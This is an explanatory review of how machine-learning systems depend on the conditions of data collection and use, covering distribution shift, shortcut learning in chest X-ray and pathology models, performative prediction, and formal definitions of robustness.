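# Context sensitivity and robustness of learning systems when the conditions of data collection and use change

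## What does it mean for a learning system to depend on its context?

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its developers gather the examples from particular people, places and instruments, and other people then use the system where some of these conditions differ. Context sensitivity is how much the system's performance depends on these conditions. Robustness is roughly the opposite. A system is robust if some named aspect of it stays within a stated tolerance while conditions vary within a stated range.

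In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and a network in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on Mount Sinai images reached 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai, but the same network, unchanged, reached 0.717 on images from NIH.

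| Source of training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Each row shows the same network in different contexts of use, meaning the users, inputs, surroundings, tools and decisions that a finished system works with. Each column shows results on the same test images for networks with different data-acquisition contexts, meaning the place, time, people, instruments, procedures and labelling rules behind the training data. Either context can change without the other, and either change can affect performance. On the Mount Sinai images, a network from NIH scored 0.695 and a local one 0.802, with confidence intervals far apart. The Indiana column is weaker evidence because only 39 of its 3,807 images were positive for pneumonia and the intervals overlap.

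After a model fails, developers sometimes change the context in which they collect its training data. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* (Eggleton, Ryan and Gallego, 2026) describes a model for detecting a tear in the body's main artery. Its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at an outside hospital. Further training on that hospital's data raised it to 0.74, recovering less than half of the loss.

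### From choosing a task to using the system

Context affects every step of supervised learning (learning from examples labelled with the right answer). *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) divides the process into four steps: conceptualising the task, collecting and preparing data, training and selecting a model, and deploying it.

Developers first decide what to predict, from which inputs, and how to count errors. These choices depend on the intended use. Zech and colleagues had screening in mind, so they set the alarm cut-off at the point where the network caught 95% of cases. They reset it for each test set, which a hospital could do only if it had labelled cases of its own.

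The way data is collected determines who and what the examples represent. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, none of which would have helped with real patients. Features like these, which predict the answer in the collected data but not elsewhere, are called shortcuts.

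A model can also depend on the procedures used to collect its data. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) examined whether the pattern of measurements taken by intensive-care staff helps to predict which patients will die. For models trained on MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, adding this pattern reduced the log loss (a penalty that grows with confident errors) by 0.00564 on that database. When these models were tested on eICU, which covers many American hospitals, the addition raised the loss by 0.00106, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. When every hospital was given equal weight, the increase was larger and statistically significant. Models trained on eICU, however, still benefited from the addition when tested on MIMIC-IV. Perhaps a model trained on data from many hospitals relies less on the measuring habits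 of any one, though the comparison does not establish this.

The collected examples also need labels. In the pneumonia study, the three data sources each used a different procedure to decide which images to label "pneumonia". Curators in Indiana read the written reports and labelled the images by hand. NIH used software with handcrafted language rules, and Mount Sinai used an algorithm trained on 405 reports.

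During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its error on one part of the data, the training set. Developers compare candidate models on a second part, the validation set, and estimate the chosen model's error on a third, the test set. If all three parts come from one hospital, this process favours whatever works at that hospital. Developers can also add altered copies of examples, such as mirrored or rotated images, which builds in a guess about which changes should not affect the answer. After deployment, the model receives live data, often uncleaned, and its predictions have practical consequences.

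### What a random split can test

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) presents the division into training and test data as the one simple trick on which the field depends. The division is needed because of overfitting. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (Schenk and Kern, 2024) explains that a model partly fits the random noise in its training examples, so its error on them is systematically too low. Measuring error on fresh data avoids this bias.

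Honest, that is, under an assumption. Let P be the probability distribution that produced the data, X the input and Y the correct answer. The usual theory takes all examples to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): each is a separate draw from the same P, and no draw influences another. For a finished model f, the average loss on n test examples then estimates the expected loss

R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(X), Y)]

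without bias, and the typical size of the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

All of this concerns P. When a developer shuffles one hospital's images and sets aside a fifth for testing, both parts contain the same scanners, kinds of patient and labelling rules. The test can therefore reveal overfitting but not what happens elsewhere. In use, the data come from some other distribution Q, and the loss that matters is R_Q(f). A test set ten times larger gives a more precise estimate of R_P(f) but no information about the gap R_Q(f) − R_P(f). *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes writing this gap as a sum of contributions, one for each assumption a benchmark makes about use. The size of each contribution depends on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions, so the breakdown is a rough guide to what to check first rather than a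 measurement.

A random split is still the right choice for some purposes. *Beyond IID* (2026) describes two people with the same table of bank transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds for investigators. Her labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same historical pool, so a random split matches her task. Bob wants to stop frauds as they happen, so he should train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. A random split would give his model access to patterns from the future. Alice's examples need only be exchangeable, not independent, which means that reordering them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. A system that will face new hospitals or customers should be tested with a grouped split, which puts all records from any one hospital or customer in either the training set or the test set.

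Randomly splitting data into training and test sets can overstate how well a system will perform under new conditions. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that locate a person in a mine from a smartphone's readings of small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the random split overstated performance by 0.14 compared with a test on an unfamiliar phone, and by 0.41 compared with a test on an unfamiliar person. One cause was that the systems read overlapping 14-second stretches of the same walk. Shuffling therefore put near-copies of training examples into the test set, so the two sets were not independent even within the original mine.

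### Three ways for the data to change

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. To sort the possibilities, it helps to factor the joint distribution in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each answer is for a given input. P(Y) describes how often each answer occurs, and P(X|Y) describes how likely each input is for a given answer.

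In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. A drawn cat is still a cat, but the program has learned to recognize cats only from photographs. How far new inputs are from the training examples affects how well a model predicts. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) ranked a hospital's patients by their similarity to the data from four other hospitals, on which a model had been developed. At one hospital, the prediction error rose slowly as similarity fell, then jumped in the least similar tenth of patients.

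In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, more patients have influenza in winter than in summer, but the disease looks the same in both seasons. Label shift can greatly change how often a positive diagnosis is correct. Suppose a detector catches 90% of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of other patients. About 82% of its alarms would be correct at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images were positive, but only about 10% would be correct at NIH, where 1.2% were. Its AUC would be the same at both, because AUC measures how well the detector ranks sick patients above healthy ones, regardless of how many there are of each. The drop in AUC from 0.802 to 0.717 therefore cannot come from the difference in prevalence alone. The images or their labels must also have differed.

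Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which means that the same input now has a different correct answer. Americans in different regions use different words for a soft drink, so a program that names the drink in a picture can be right in one state and wrong in another.

As a rule of thumb, the chapter suggests assuming covariate shift when the input causes the answer, and label shift when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Some assumption is unavoidable. If the correct label for every "cat" changed to "dog" while the pictures stayed the same, nobody could detect the change from the pictures, and no method could prepare for all changes of that sort.

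Real cases rarely involve only one type of shift, and writers use the terms differently. Freiesleben and Grote's example of label shift is a model that recognises COVID-19 from the symptoms of 2020 and fails in late 2022, when new variants less often caused a dry cough or a loss of smell. By the definitions above, this is concept shift, because P(X|Y) has changed and the same symptoms indicate the disease with a different probability. Names such as "temporal", "environmental" or "group" shift describe where a change comes from rather than which factor changed. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes treat these two classifications as largely independent.

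### Drift, and predictions that change the world

Any of these changes can be slow. Drift is distribution shift that builds up gradually, for example as the lens of a traffic camera wears, new products enter the advertising market, or job titles change their meaning. Many authors call all of this "concept drift", whichever factor changes. A test on the day of release cannot detect it. Platte and colleagues returned to one of their mines after 34 months with unchanged models. In 95% of repeated training runs, the models still reached a precision of at least 0.39, or 16.5 times the level of chance, on the places that remained accessible. It is hard to say how much of the loss was due to age, because the phone and the person carrying it were also new, and the researchers had to reconstruct the location markers from old plans.

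Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish such self-fulfilling predictions from self-negating ones. A navigation service makes a self-negating prediction when it recommends the fastest road and so many drivers take it that the road clogs. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that none of those drivers is trying to manipulate anything. Some institutions want to prove their predictions wrong, such as a school that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate and then helps them.

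Formally, a distribution D(θ), which depends on the parameters θ of the released model, replaces the fixed distribution P. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. The input X is +1 or −1, the model predicts the probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the effect of X without the model, and ε measures how strongly the prediction shifts the outcome. If μ = ε = 0.2, data collected before the model is used give θ = 0.2. Once the model is in use, the true effect becomes 0.24. Retraining therefore gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and the values converge to μ/(1−ε) = 0.25. At this point, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable, predictions match the outcomes they help to produce, and retraining changes nothing.

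Yet squared error is smallest at μ/(1−2ε), or about 0.33. For X = +1 the model then predicts an 83% chance, but the event happens 77% of the time. The exaggeration reduces the error because it pushes outcomes closer to certainty, and near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the difference between learning about people and steering them. Retraining is also proven to settle only if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. Without these conditions, the cycle can go on indefinitely.

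### Language models and agents

For an X-ray classifier, an environment is one setting that produces data in its own way, such as a hospital, a camera or a year. Language models need a broader definition. They are usually foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists in-context learning as one means of adaptation, in which instructions and examples in the prompt change the model's behaviour while its parameters stay fixed. The input X is therefore all the text the model receives, including the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents that a search has added. Engineers call this text "the context", but it is only one part of the context of use, which also includes who is asking and what they will do with the answer. The environment of an agent,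 a model that acts through tools, also includes files, websites, programs and other agents. The agent's actions change its later inputs, so the inputs within a task are not independent draws.

### Shifts without intent, and attacks

Freiesleben and Grote distinguish natural shifts from adversarial attacks. Natural shifts include new lighting in the X-ray room, a camera with a different resolution, and a change in the patient population. An attack is a change designed to cause an error, such as adding noise that people cannot see to a picture of a harmless mole until a classifier labels it as cancer. A natural shift produces the distribution Q without regard to the model's weak points, so the average loss under Q is a sensible measure. An attacker looks for those weak points, so the relevant measure is the greatest loss that any permitted change can cause. A system that copes well with new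 cameras may therefore still fail against designed noise.

The subject here is shift without hostile intent, though its border with attacks is not perfectly sharp, since people who adapt to a model also act on purpose. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention a family that buys books because a model treats the number of books at home as a sign of a promising student. The purchase weakens the correlation the model relies on, but the family wants a university place, not a wrong prediction, so such adaptation belongs with performative shift. A spammer who rewrites a message until it passes the filter is an attacker, because the spammer wants the filter to misclassify the message.

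## How do the circumstances of data collection shape what a system learns?

Every collection of photographs carries traces of how people gathered it, and a neural network can detect traces that people miss. In 2011 the computer vision researchers Torralba and Efros proposed a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a model identifies which of several image collections a picture came from. Their models did this with high accuracy, and they also found that a model trained on one collection did well only on that collection.

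Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of naming an image's source with three far larger collections: photographs from the website Flickr and two sets of captioned images from across the internet. They trained a network on a million images from each. It identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. As a control, they drew several "datasets" at random from a single collection. The network could then tell these apart only by memorising individual images, which soon became impossible as the number of images grew. The real collections must therefore differ in regular ways. In another test, Liu and He trained a network on the pooled images without source labels, froze it, and fitted a simple classifier to its output. The classifier still reached 78%, so the network's features contained information about the source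 even though it had not been trained to identify it.

A recognisable data source causes problems only when it also predicts the answer, which can happen in several ways.

### Who and what people sample

Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays in the pneumonia study came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana images came from outpatients. Zech and colleagues think this difference is one reason pneumonia was so much more common in the Mount Sinai images. The Mount Sinai patients were also older, averaging 63 years compared with 47 at NIH. A network trained at Mount Sinai therefore learns mostly what pneumonia looks like in older and very ill people.

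The date of collection also affects what a system learns. ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photographs used to train and compare image classifiers, consists mostly of pictures taken before 2009. *SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025) tested a range of classifiers on images of modern mobile phones, and most of those trained on ImageNet did poorly. Only models that had learned from captioned web images, without later training on ImageNet, recognised the phones.

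### The instrument and its settings

At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards used portable X-ray machines from Konica Minolta and the emergency department used machines from Fujifilm. A network correctly identified which department each of 6,254 test images came from. Pneumonia was also more common in portable images from the wards (41.1%) than in those from the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of the machine could help predict the diagnosis even within one hospital.

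An ordinary camera also adds variation to images. Three settings control brightness, and *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes the side effect of each: raising the ISO, the sensitivity of the sensor, can add noise, a slower shutter blurs whatever moves, and a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus. Kotseruba and Tsotsos checked these settings for 13 widely used image collections and found that photographers had used automatic mode for half to four-fifths of the pictures, so most training images are well exposed.

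Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed 100 table-top scenes of cups, backpacks and other everyday objects at two fixed light levels, with more than 700 combinations of camera settings. The 23 classifiers they tested did best on well-exposed pictures, where eight of the ten best models matched or beat their ImageNet scores. All 23 did worse on dark and washed-out pictures, especially dark ones. Some of that loss would occur with any training data, because a nearly black photograph holds little information. Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested models that were already trained, so their results do not separate this part of the loss from the effect of the training data.

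### Preparation and processing

After an instrument records an image, people may crop, compress, resize and store it before it enters a dataset. Mount Sinai's archive held the emergency department's X-rays with inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and with distinctive text in the image. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. They also shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, a common step that lets developers start from a network already trained on ImageNet. Shrinking removes fine signs of disease but keeps coarse differences between hospitals, which can make a network rely more on those differences.

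The size of a printed photograph can affect how well classifiers recognize what it shows. The benchmark ImageNet-ES-Diverse consists of photographs of printed photographs, taken under varied lighting to test how classifiers cope with changes in light. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in four versions, using 20 of the original photographs. With the camera on automatic exposure, classifiers got 28.4% of the released benchmark's pictures right. They got 53.9% right in the version closest to the published description, and 86.3% when the researchers enlarged the prints.

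Lens, a method that chooses the exposure at which the classifier is most confident, beat automatic exposure by about 21 percentage points on the benchmark's released pictures but trailed it slightly in all four new versions. The exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable, because twenty photographs are a small sample and the original description leaves out some details of the printing. Still, a good part of the benchmark's difficulty seems to have come from the prints rather than the lighting, which was meant to make it hard.

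### Who labels, and by what rule

Mount Sinai's labelling software marked an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues give this rule, which was looser than those at NIH and in Indiana, as the other reason for the high rate of positives. A network trained on these labels learns to find images that might fit pneumonia, which is a slightly different task from finding pneumonia. ImageNet has a milder form of the problem. Its labels for cups and mugs, and for laptops and notebooks, are so inconsistent that Kotseruba and Tsotsos had to accept either label in each pair.

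Experts also disagree about labels. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands, and the line between patterns 3 and 4 influences whether doctors treat a tumour or only watch it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that agreement between graders has a kappa of 0.43 to 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the paper's own data, trained pre-medical students drew the labels under the supervision of senior reviewers, and a pathologist with more than 30 years of experience did the final check. Despite this care, a model trained on the data still learns where one team draws the line, and a high score against the same team's labels would not show that another hospital agrees.

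### What nobody recorded

Some differences between places never reach the dataset. Let U be an unrecorded variable. The relation between input and answer that a model can learn is then an average over U:

P(Y|X) = Σ_u P(Y|X, U=u) P(U=u|X)

Doctors diagnose pneumonia, for example, from symptoms as well as from the X-ray. Suppose that a certain shadow on the lung means pneumonia in 80% of patients with a fever and 20% of patients without one. On a ward where three-quarters of the patients with this shadow have a fever, the shadow means pneumonia 65% of the time. In a clinic where only a quarter of them do, the figure is 35%. For a model that receives only the image, this difference is concept shift, even though the disease and the X-ray are the same in both places.

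Technical details are often missing too. Kotseruba and Tsotsos could recover all three camera settings for only 3.3% of the 1.3 billion images listed in their 13 collections. For the rest, nobody can check whether the settings correlate with the labels.

### Why training favours the shortcut

Training lowers the error on the collected data by using any pattern that helps. Suppose hospital A supplies 900 malignant and 100 benign tissue slides, hospital B supplies 100 malignant and 900 benign ones, and each hospital has its own scanner. A rule that labels slides from scanner A malignant and those from scanner B benign is right 90% of the time. A rule based on a real feature of the tissue is right 85% of the time. Assume also that the two are independent given the diagnosis, so that among malignant slides, or among benign ones, knowing the scanner doesn't help predict the tissue feature. The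 2,000 slides then divide as follows.

| | Tissue feature right | Tissue feature wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner right | 1,530 | 270 |
| Scanner wrong | 170 | 30 |

Predictions based on the scanner and on the tissue differ for 440 slides, of which the scanner gives the correct label for 270 and the tissue for 170. The rule with the fewest errors therefore always uses the scanner. A test on a random split of the same slides would confirm its 90% accuracy. But if a third hospital buys scanner A and sends equal numbers of malignant and benign slides, the rule labels all of them malignant and is right half the time, while the tissue feature is still right for 85%.

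The problem in this example is slightly less severe in practice because most models output a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer. By Bayes' rule, a slide from scanner A has a 98% probability of malignancy if the tissue looks malignant and 61% if it looks benign. At the third hospital, a model that had learned both features correctly would still rank the slides as well as the tissue feature does, and a cut-off between 61% and 98% would restore the 85% accuracy, but finding that cut-off would require labelled slides from that hospital. A real network may also never learn the tissue feature well if it already gets low error by using the scanner.

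The scanner helps predict the kind of slide only because of the imbalance. If both hospitals had sent 500 slides of each kind, the best rule would use the tissue alone. Zech and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment on real X-rays. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

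| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on test images from the hospitals it was trained on. Its scores on the Indiana images moved in the opposite direction, though they are imprecise because Indiana had so few positive cases. The same effect explains why the network trained on the full data from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test images, far above its score on either hospital's images separately. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images.

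### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right, which differ between hospitals, but it could identify the source without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the source.

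In a more extreme case, several teams published COVID-19 detectors trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive X-rays from figures in scientific papers and other web sources, and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. The detector lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

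DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models' performance dropped as much, so the size of the network did not explain it. The labelling rules also differed. Images in scientific papers probably show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have clear lungs. But the performance gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

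Direct edits to the images gave stronger evidence. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. The position of the collarbones depends on how the patient stands, and moving them to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. A second network, trained to make negative images look positive, made the lungs more opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but also changed markers and image borders. The detectors could therefore have used real signs of disease as well as features unrelated to it.

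Collecting both positive and negative images from one region did not fix the problem. Detectors trained on the Spanish images did well on new Spanish images and badly on the first dataset. One remaining difference was that the positives came from more hospitals and a later period than the negatives. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* is somewhat more encouraging about curation. It uses networks called "detectives", each of which looks for one known shortcut. Sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts.

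A shortcut can also survive external validation, which means testing on data from a place or time that contributed nothing to training. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both new and original hospitals. If men have COVID-19 more often in both places, a detector can use sex to improve its results in both. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network can learn to rely on the tube, and it will then perform well at every hospital whose archive contains treated patients. It may still miss patients in an emergency department who need a tube but have not yet received one.

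### Tissue slides and the laboratory's signature

Researchers have measured these effects most closely in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from thin slices of stained tissue. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong et al., 2026) describes how laboratories differ in the way they take the biopsy and prepare, cut, stain and scan the tissue. Developers now train foundation models on up to millions of scanned slides, mostly without diagnostic labels. These models are encoders that turn a small patch of a slide into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. A hospital can then train a simple classifier on the embeddings with few labelled examples. Training without labels captures whatever distinguishes one image from another, including the laboratory's technique.

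In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) asked which similarity dominates in ten of these encoders, that of disease or that of origin. They used 2,000 patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch i they found the k = 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and counted how many had the same cancer type y and how many came from the same centre c. The Robustness Index is the ratio of the two totals:

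R_k = Σ_i Σ_j 1(y_j = y_i) / Σ_i Σ_j 1(c_j = c_i)

where j runs over the neighbours of patch i, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. Another, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74. A simple classifier could name the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

Mistakes were also linked to the centre a patch came from. De Jong and colleagues classified patches by their nearest neighbours and looked at the neighbours responsible for each wrong answer. If the centre had no effect, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did.

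Kömen and colleagues extended the work into a public benchmark, PathoROB. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, it covers about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. They tested 20 encoders and could identify a patch's medical centre from its embedding with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch normal because it associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. Encoders trained on more varied data or on images together with text reports did better, but all 20 had deficits.

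PathoROB also changed the index. In the original ratio, a neighbour with the same disease from the same centre adds to both totals, so it doesn't show which similarity is stronger. The new index counts only neighbours that match in either disease or centre, but not both. It is the proportion of these that match in disease, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a weakness in this version too. They used Camelyon, a set of 20,400 patches of tumour and normal tissue. Depending on the encoder, only 10% to 46% of the patches had any informative neighbour among their 11 nearest, and the rest dropped out of the score. A single pooled number also hides which patches are at risk. Their alternative gives every patch i a margin of its own:

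margin(i) = (d_other − d_same) / (d_other + d_same)

Here d_same is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same biology from other centres, and d_other is the average distance to the five nearest patches with different biology from the same centre. The margin is positive when biology dominates around that patch and negative when the centre does. The results for five of the 20 encoders show how widely they vary. Both accuracies are balanced, so each class counts equally.

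| Encoder | Accuracy for tumour | Accuracy for centre | Median margin | Patches with margin of zero or less | Mean margin of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 47.0% | −0.19 |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 |

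The centre could be recovered from all 20 encoders with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. The median margin was positive for thirteen encoders and negative for seven. A median of 0.20 means that, for a typical patch, the misleading neighbours are 1.5 times as far away as the helpful ones. For Hibou-L, the helpful neighbours are about 2.6 times as far away as the misleading ones. The worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin in every encoder, so even the best encoders have patches around which the centre dominates.

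CONCH and Hibou-L recover the tumour equally well and both encode the centre, yet they lie near opposite ends of the range, so encoding the centre is not harmful in itself. An embedding has hundreds of numbers, and a classifier can ignore those that reflect a laboratory's stain, just as the best rule ignores the scanner when both hospitals send balanced slides. Encoding the centre does harm when a tumour patch resembles healthy tissue from its own laboratory more than it resembles tumours from elsewhere, because the classifier goes by the stronger resemblance.

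Grisi and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on data in which they made the centre more and more predictive of the diagnosis. Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy. On Camelyon, the rank correlation was 0.88 for new patches from the training centres and 0.64 for patches from other centres, where unfamiliar slides also reduce accuracy. How strongly the centre is encoded still matters. Ranking the encoders by how accurately the centre can be predicted from their features almost exactly reverses their ranking by margin (a correlation of −0.94). This is partly expected, because the test for the centre also uses nearest neighbours and so partly measures the same thing.

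Ebbert and Della Corte report an exception. Among seven encoders, HistoEncoder, trained on prostate tissue, revealed most clearly which slide a patch came from (90.3% accuracy; chance is 11.1%). It was also the best at grading cancer on unseen slides (59.7%). The test used only nine slides, all from one hospital, so this is a hint at most.

The harm from differences between hospitals also seems to depend on which classifier a hospital builds on top of the encoder. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amorr and Naranjo, 2025) compared eight encoders on 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. Tumour classification tended to be worse with encoders that grouped slides by hospital. This tendency was slightly stronger for a classifier that compares each slide with the average slide of each tumour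 type than for one that learns how much weight to give each patch. Eight encoders are too few to say much about that difference, but with one of them, GPFM, the first classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 62% and the second 81%.

All these measures need a record of where each slide came from, and they cannot reveal the effects of unrecorded variables. "Centre" also combines the effects of the stain, the scanner and the patients, so a laboratory cannot tell from a poor score what to fix. Experiments that deliberately vary staining and scanning can separate these causes. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* describes one on soft tissue tumours in which several encoders, including Virchow, performed well despite the variation, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Developers can also weaken the signature by training an encoder further.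 *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that this raised the Robustness Index of every encoder tested.

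## What is robustness, and how is it measured?

In everyday language, a robust system keeps working when conditions change. Some technical definitions are hardly more specific. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) cites an international standards document that calls an AI system robust if it maintains its performance "under any circumstances".

No test can establish that a system is robust in all circumstances, because the possible circumstances are endless and testers can try only some of them. Every model also has some distribution on which its performance drops. If every correct label in a two-way choice were reversed, for example, a classifier that had been right 94% of the time would be right 6% of the time. Freiesleben and Grote therefore think that universal claims of robustness make little sense.

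*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) presents a theorem about robustness claims of the form "after a change, the score falls by more than ε on at most a share δ of tasks". According to the theorem, such a claim fails if the permitted changes include one that lowers the score by more than ε on any non-negligible share of tasks. The proof works only when δ is zero, because a change that causes failures on 1% of tasks does not refute a claim that allows failures on 5%. Even without the theorem, the paper's practical conclusion stands that a claim of robustness is incomplete until it specifies the tasks and changes it covers.

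### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote's definition has four parts. The target is whatever should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy. The modifier is what changes, such as the scanner. The domain is the set of changes that the claim covers, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with a tolerance α, if

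d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

The first T is the target under the original conditions. T | do(M = m) is the target after an intervention sets the modifier M to m, and d measures the distance between the two. The tolerance α is zero or positive.

The "do" comes from the mathematics of causation, where it distinguishes changing something from observing it. Suppose a hospital opens a ward for very ill patients and buys a new scanner for it. If a model does worse on images from that scanner, either the scanner or the patients could be the cause. Accuracy under do(M = new scanner) is the accuracy the model would have if the same patients were scanned on the new machine. A claim about this accuracy can be true even if nobody makes the change, but testing it requires approximating the change, for example by scanning the same tissue slides on both machines.

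The words "for every" make the definition strict, because a single bad value in the domain breaks the claim. The distance d also counts an improvement as a change. People who worry only about losses can limit only how much worse the target may get, which *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls one-sided robustness.

How much change to tolerate depends on what is at stake. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

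The target can also be something other than performance, such as a model's individual predictions or the explanations that accompany them. In these cases, stability is not always desirable. For example, saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. Freiesleben and Grote mention research in which such maps proved robust to changes in the model itself. This robustness is undesirable because a map that stays the same whatever the model does cannot explain the model.

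### Robustness of what, and robustness to what

Tamponi and colleagues accept this account but want something developers can apply more directly. They ask which aspect of performance must stay stable (robustness of what) and which changes it must withstand (robustness to what).

Which performance measure should stay stable when conditions change depends on which errors matter. A video filter for children may block some acceptable videos, but it needs high precision, the share of the videos let through that are harmless. A shop that wants to detect thieves may care more about recall, the share of thieves that the system catches, and accept false alarms. A change in conditions can reduce recall without changing precision, so the same system can be robust in precision but not in recall.

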